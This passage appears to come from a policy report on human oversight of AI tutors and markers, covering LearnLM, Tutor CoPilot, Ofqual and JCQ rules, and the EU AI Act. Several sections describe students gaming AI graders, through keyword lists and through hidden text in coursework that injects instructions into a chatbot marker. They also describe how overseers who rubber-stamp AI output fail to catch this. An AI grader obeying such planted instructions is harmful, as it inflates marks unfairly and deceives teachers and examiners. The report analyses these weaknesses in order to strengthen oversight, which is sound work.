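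The human tutors' edits suggest that they were sometimes more lenient than LearnLM. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%), typically to let a student move on after choosing the right answer. The prompt had suggested that LearnLM could ask such students to explain their answer, in case they were guessing. A student who has ruled out their first choice has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. All five tutors the researchers interviewed described students becoming frustrated with LearnLM's pacing, and letting them move on may often have been the right decision. But it also helps students who want to get through the unit without understanding it.

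Supervision may also get worse as each tutor takes on more students. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the human tutors chose the ability to support several students at the same time. The trial's design prevented a proper measurement of the time saved, but an informal simulation afterwards suggested that tutors could handle more conversations at once with LearnLM. Each extra conversation leaves less time to read each draft. To find out how many students one person can safely supervise, a school would have to plant drafts that leak the answer and count how many tutors approve at different workloads.

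### An AI that advises the human tutor

In Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford, a human tutor runs the session and the AI suggests what to do next. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutor had access to the system. This figure includes tutors who had access but didn't use it. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year of use might raise scores on a standard achievement test by only 0.024 standard deviations.

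This result can't be compared directly with the 5.5 points in the Eedi trial. The outcomes were different, and Eedi compared a human tutor working alone with an AI that did most of the writing rather than assisting with it. How each design works when the human tutor pays little attention matters more for gaming. At Eedi, a tutor who approves a message carelessly sends out whatever the AI drafted, including a solution, whereas an AI adviser's suggestion has no effect until the tutor decides to use it. Tutors in the Stanford study also criticised some suggestions, for example because the language didn't suit the student's grade, so at least some of them were judging the advice. But a persistent student can wear down a human tutor too, and an AI adviser doesn't prevent that.

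### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human judgement, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair, but it doesn't list gaming as a reason. Ofqual (2026) repeated the position in January 2026 and described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual published an updated policy paper on 16 July 2026, and its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, said the regulatory approach "remains the same".

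The rule against using AI as the sole marker depends on how Ofqual defines an assessor. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, Ofqual's definition is a person who uses a set of criteria to judge the level a learner has reached. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading the answer hasn't made that judgement, so having a person involved isn't enough to meet the rule. But it would be hard to tell from the records whether a marker who agreed with the AI had made a judgement.

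Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could help with quality assurance, such as by detecting unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, as Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports. As with check scoring, a student would gain almost nothing by fooling AI used this way. The rule's other main benefit is that it simplifies appeals. Students can request a second human review of a mark, which Bauckham said would be "complex and difficult" to administer if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

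The rule may also not cover the graders that are easiest to game. Ofqual's 2024 paper distinguishes AI from computer-based marking in which human experts set the criteria and the system can't adapt beyond them. A keyword grader like Edgenuity's, which students fooled with lists of words, would seem not to count as AI under that distinction.

The English rules now leave the most room for AI marking in coursework. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards, has issued guidance that lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help mark it. In press reports in November 2026, Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, strongly objected that teachers had received no training, that they could use any chatbot they liked, and that nobody had shown that general chatbots mark fairly. The council replied that AI must never be the "sole or primary"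 means of marking, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*.

The word "primary" matters because it rules out a teacher who merely confirms the chatbot's mark. But hidden text is much easier to include in coursework than in an exam, because students have plenty of time and often submit a file. A teacher who uploads that file passes the hidden text to the chatbot without seeing it. The possible gain is limited in the subjects that worry Bauckham most. Extended-writing coursework counts for 20% of A-level history and English, so a trick that added a tenth of the coursework marks would add 2% of the total. That could still move a student across a grade boundary. A teacher could remove most of the risk by marking the work before consulting the chatbot.

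Ofqual requires awarding organisations to take "all reasonable steps" against malpractice. Its advice note, *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), applies this requirement to learners' use of AI tools, which is a different problem from manipulating an AI grader.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponed duties include human oversight, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

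Lewis Silkin points out that not every educational AI system is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems, as adopted in 2024, includes AI intended to evaluate learning outcomes, which covers graders. A tutor that gives hints but doesn't assess the student may fall outside the list.

Article 14 of the 2024 text addresses anchoring more directly than Ofqual's rule does. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. But being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it, and the article sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. Markers could still approve nearly every inflated score even if their exam board trained them about automation bias and let them override the AI.

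The Act deals with deliberate manipulation separately, in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. This arguably covers a student who injects instructions into an essay, but it is less clear that it covers one who pads an essay with rare words. The requirement applies to the software, so a provider could meet it by adding a guard model, without changing what the human marker does. To show that markers would also find exploits, an exam board would have to plant some and publish how many its markers caught. Neither Ofqual's sole-marker rule nor Article 14 explicitly requires this.
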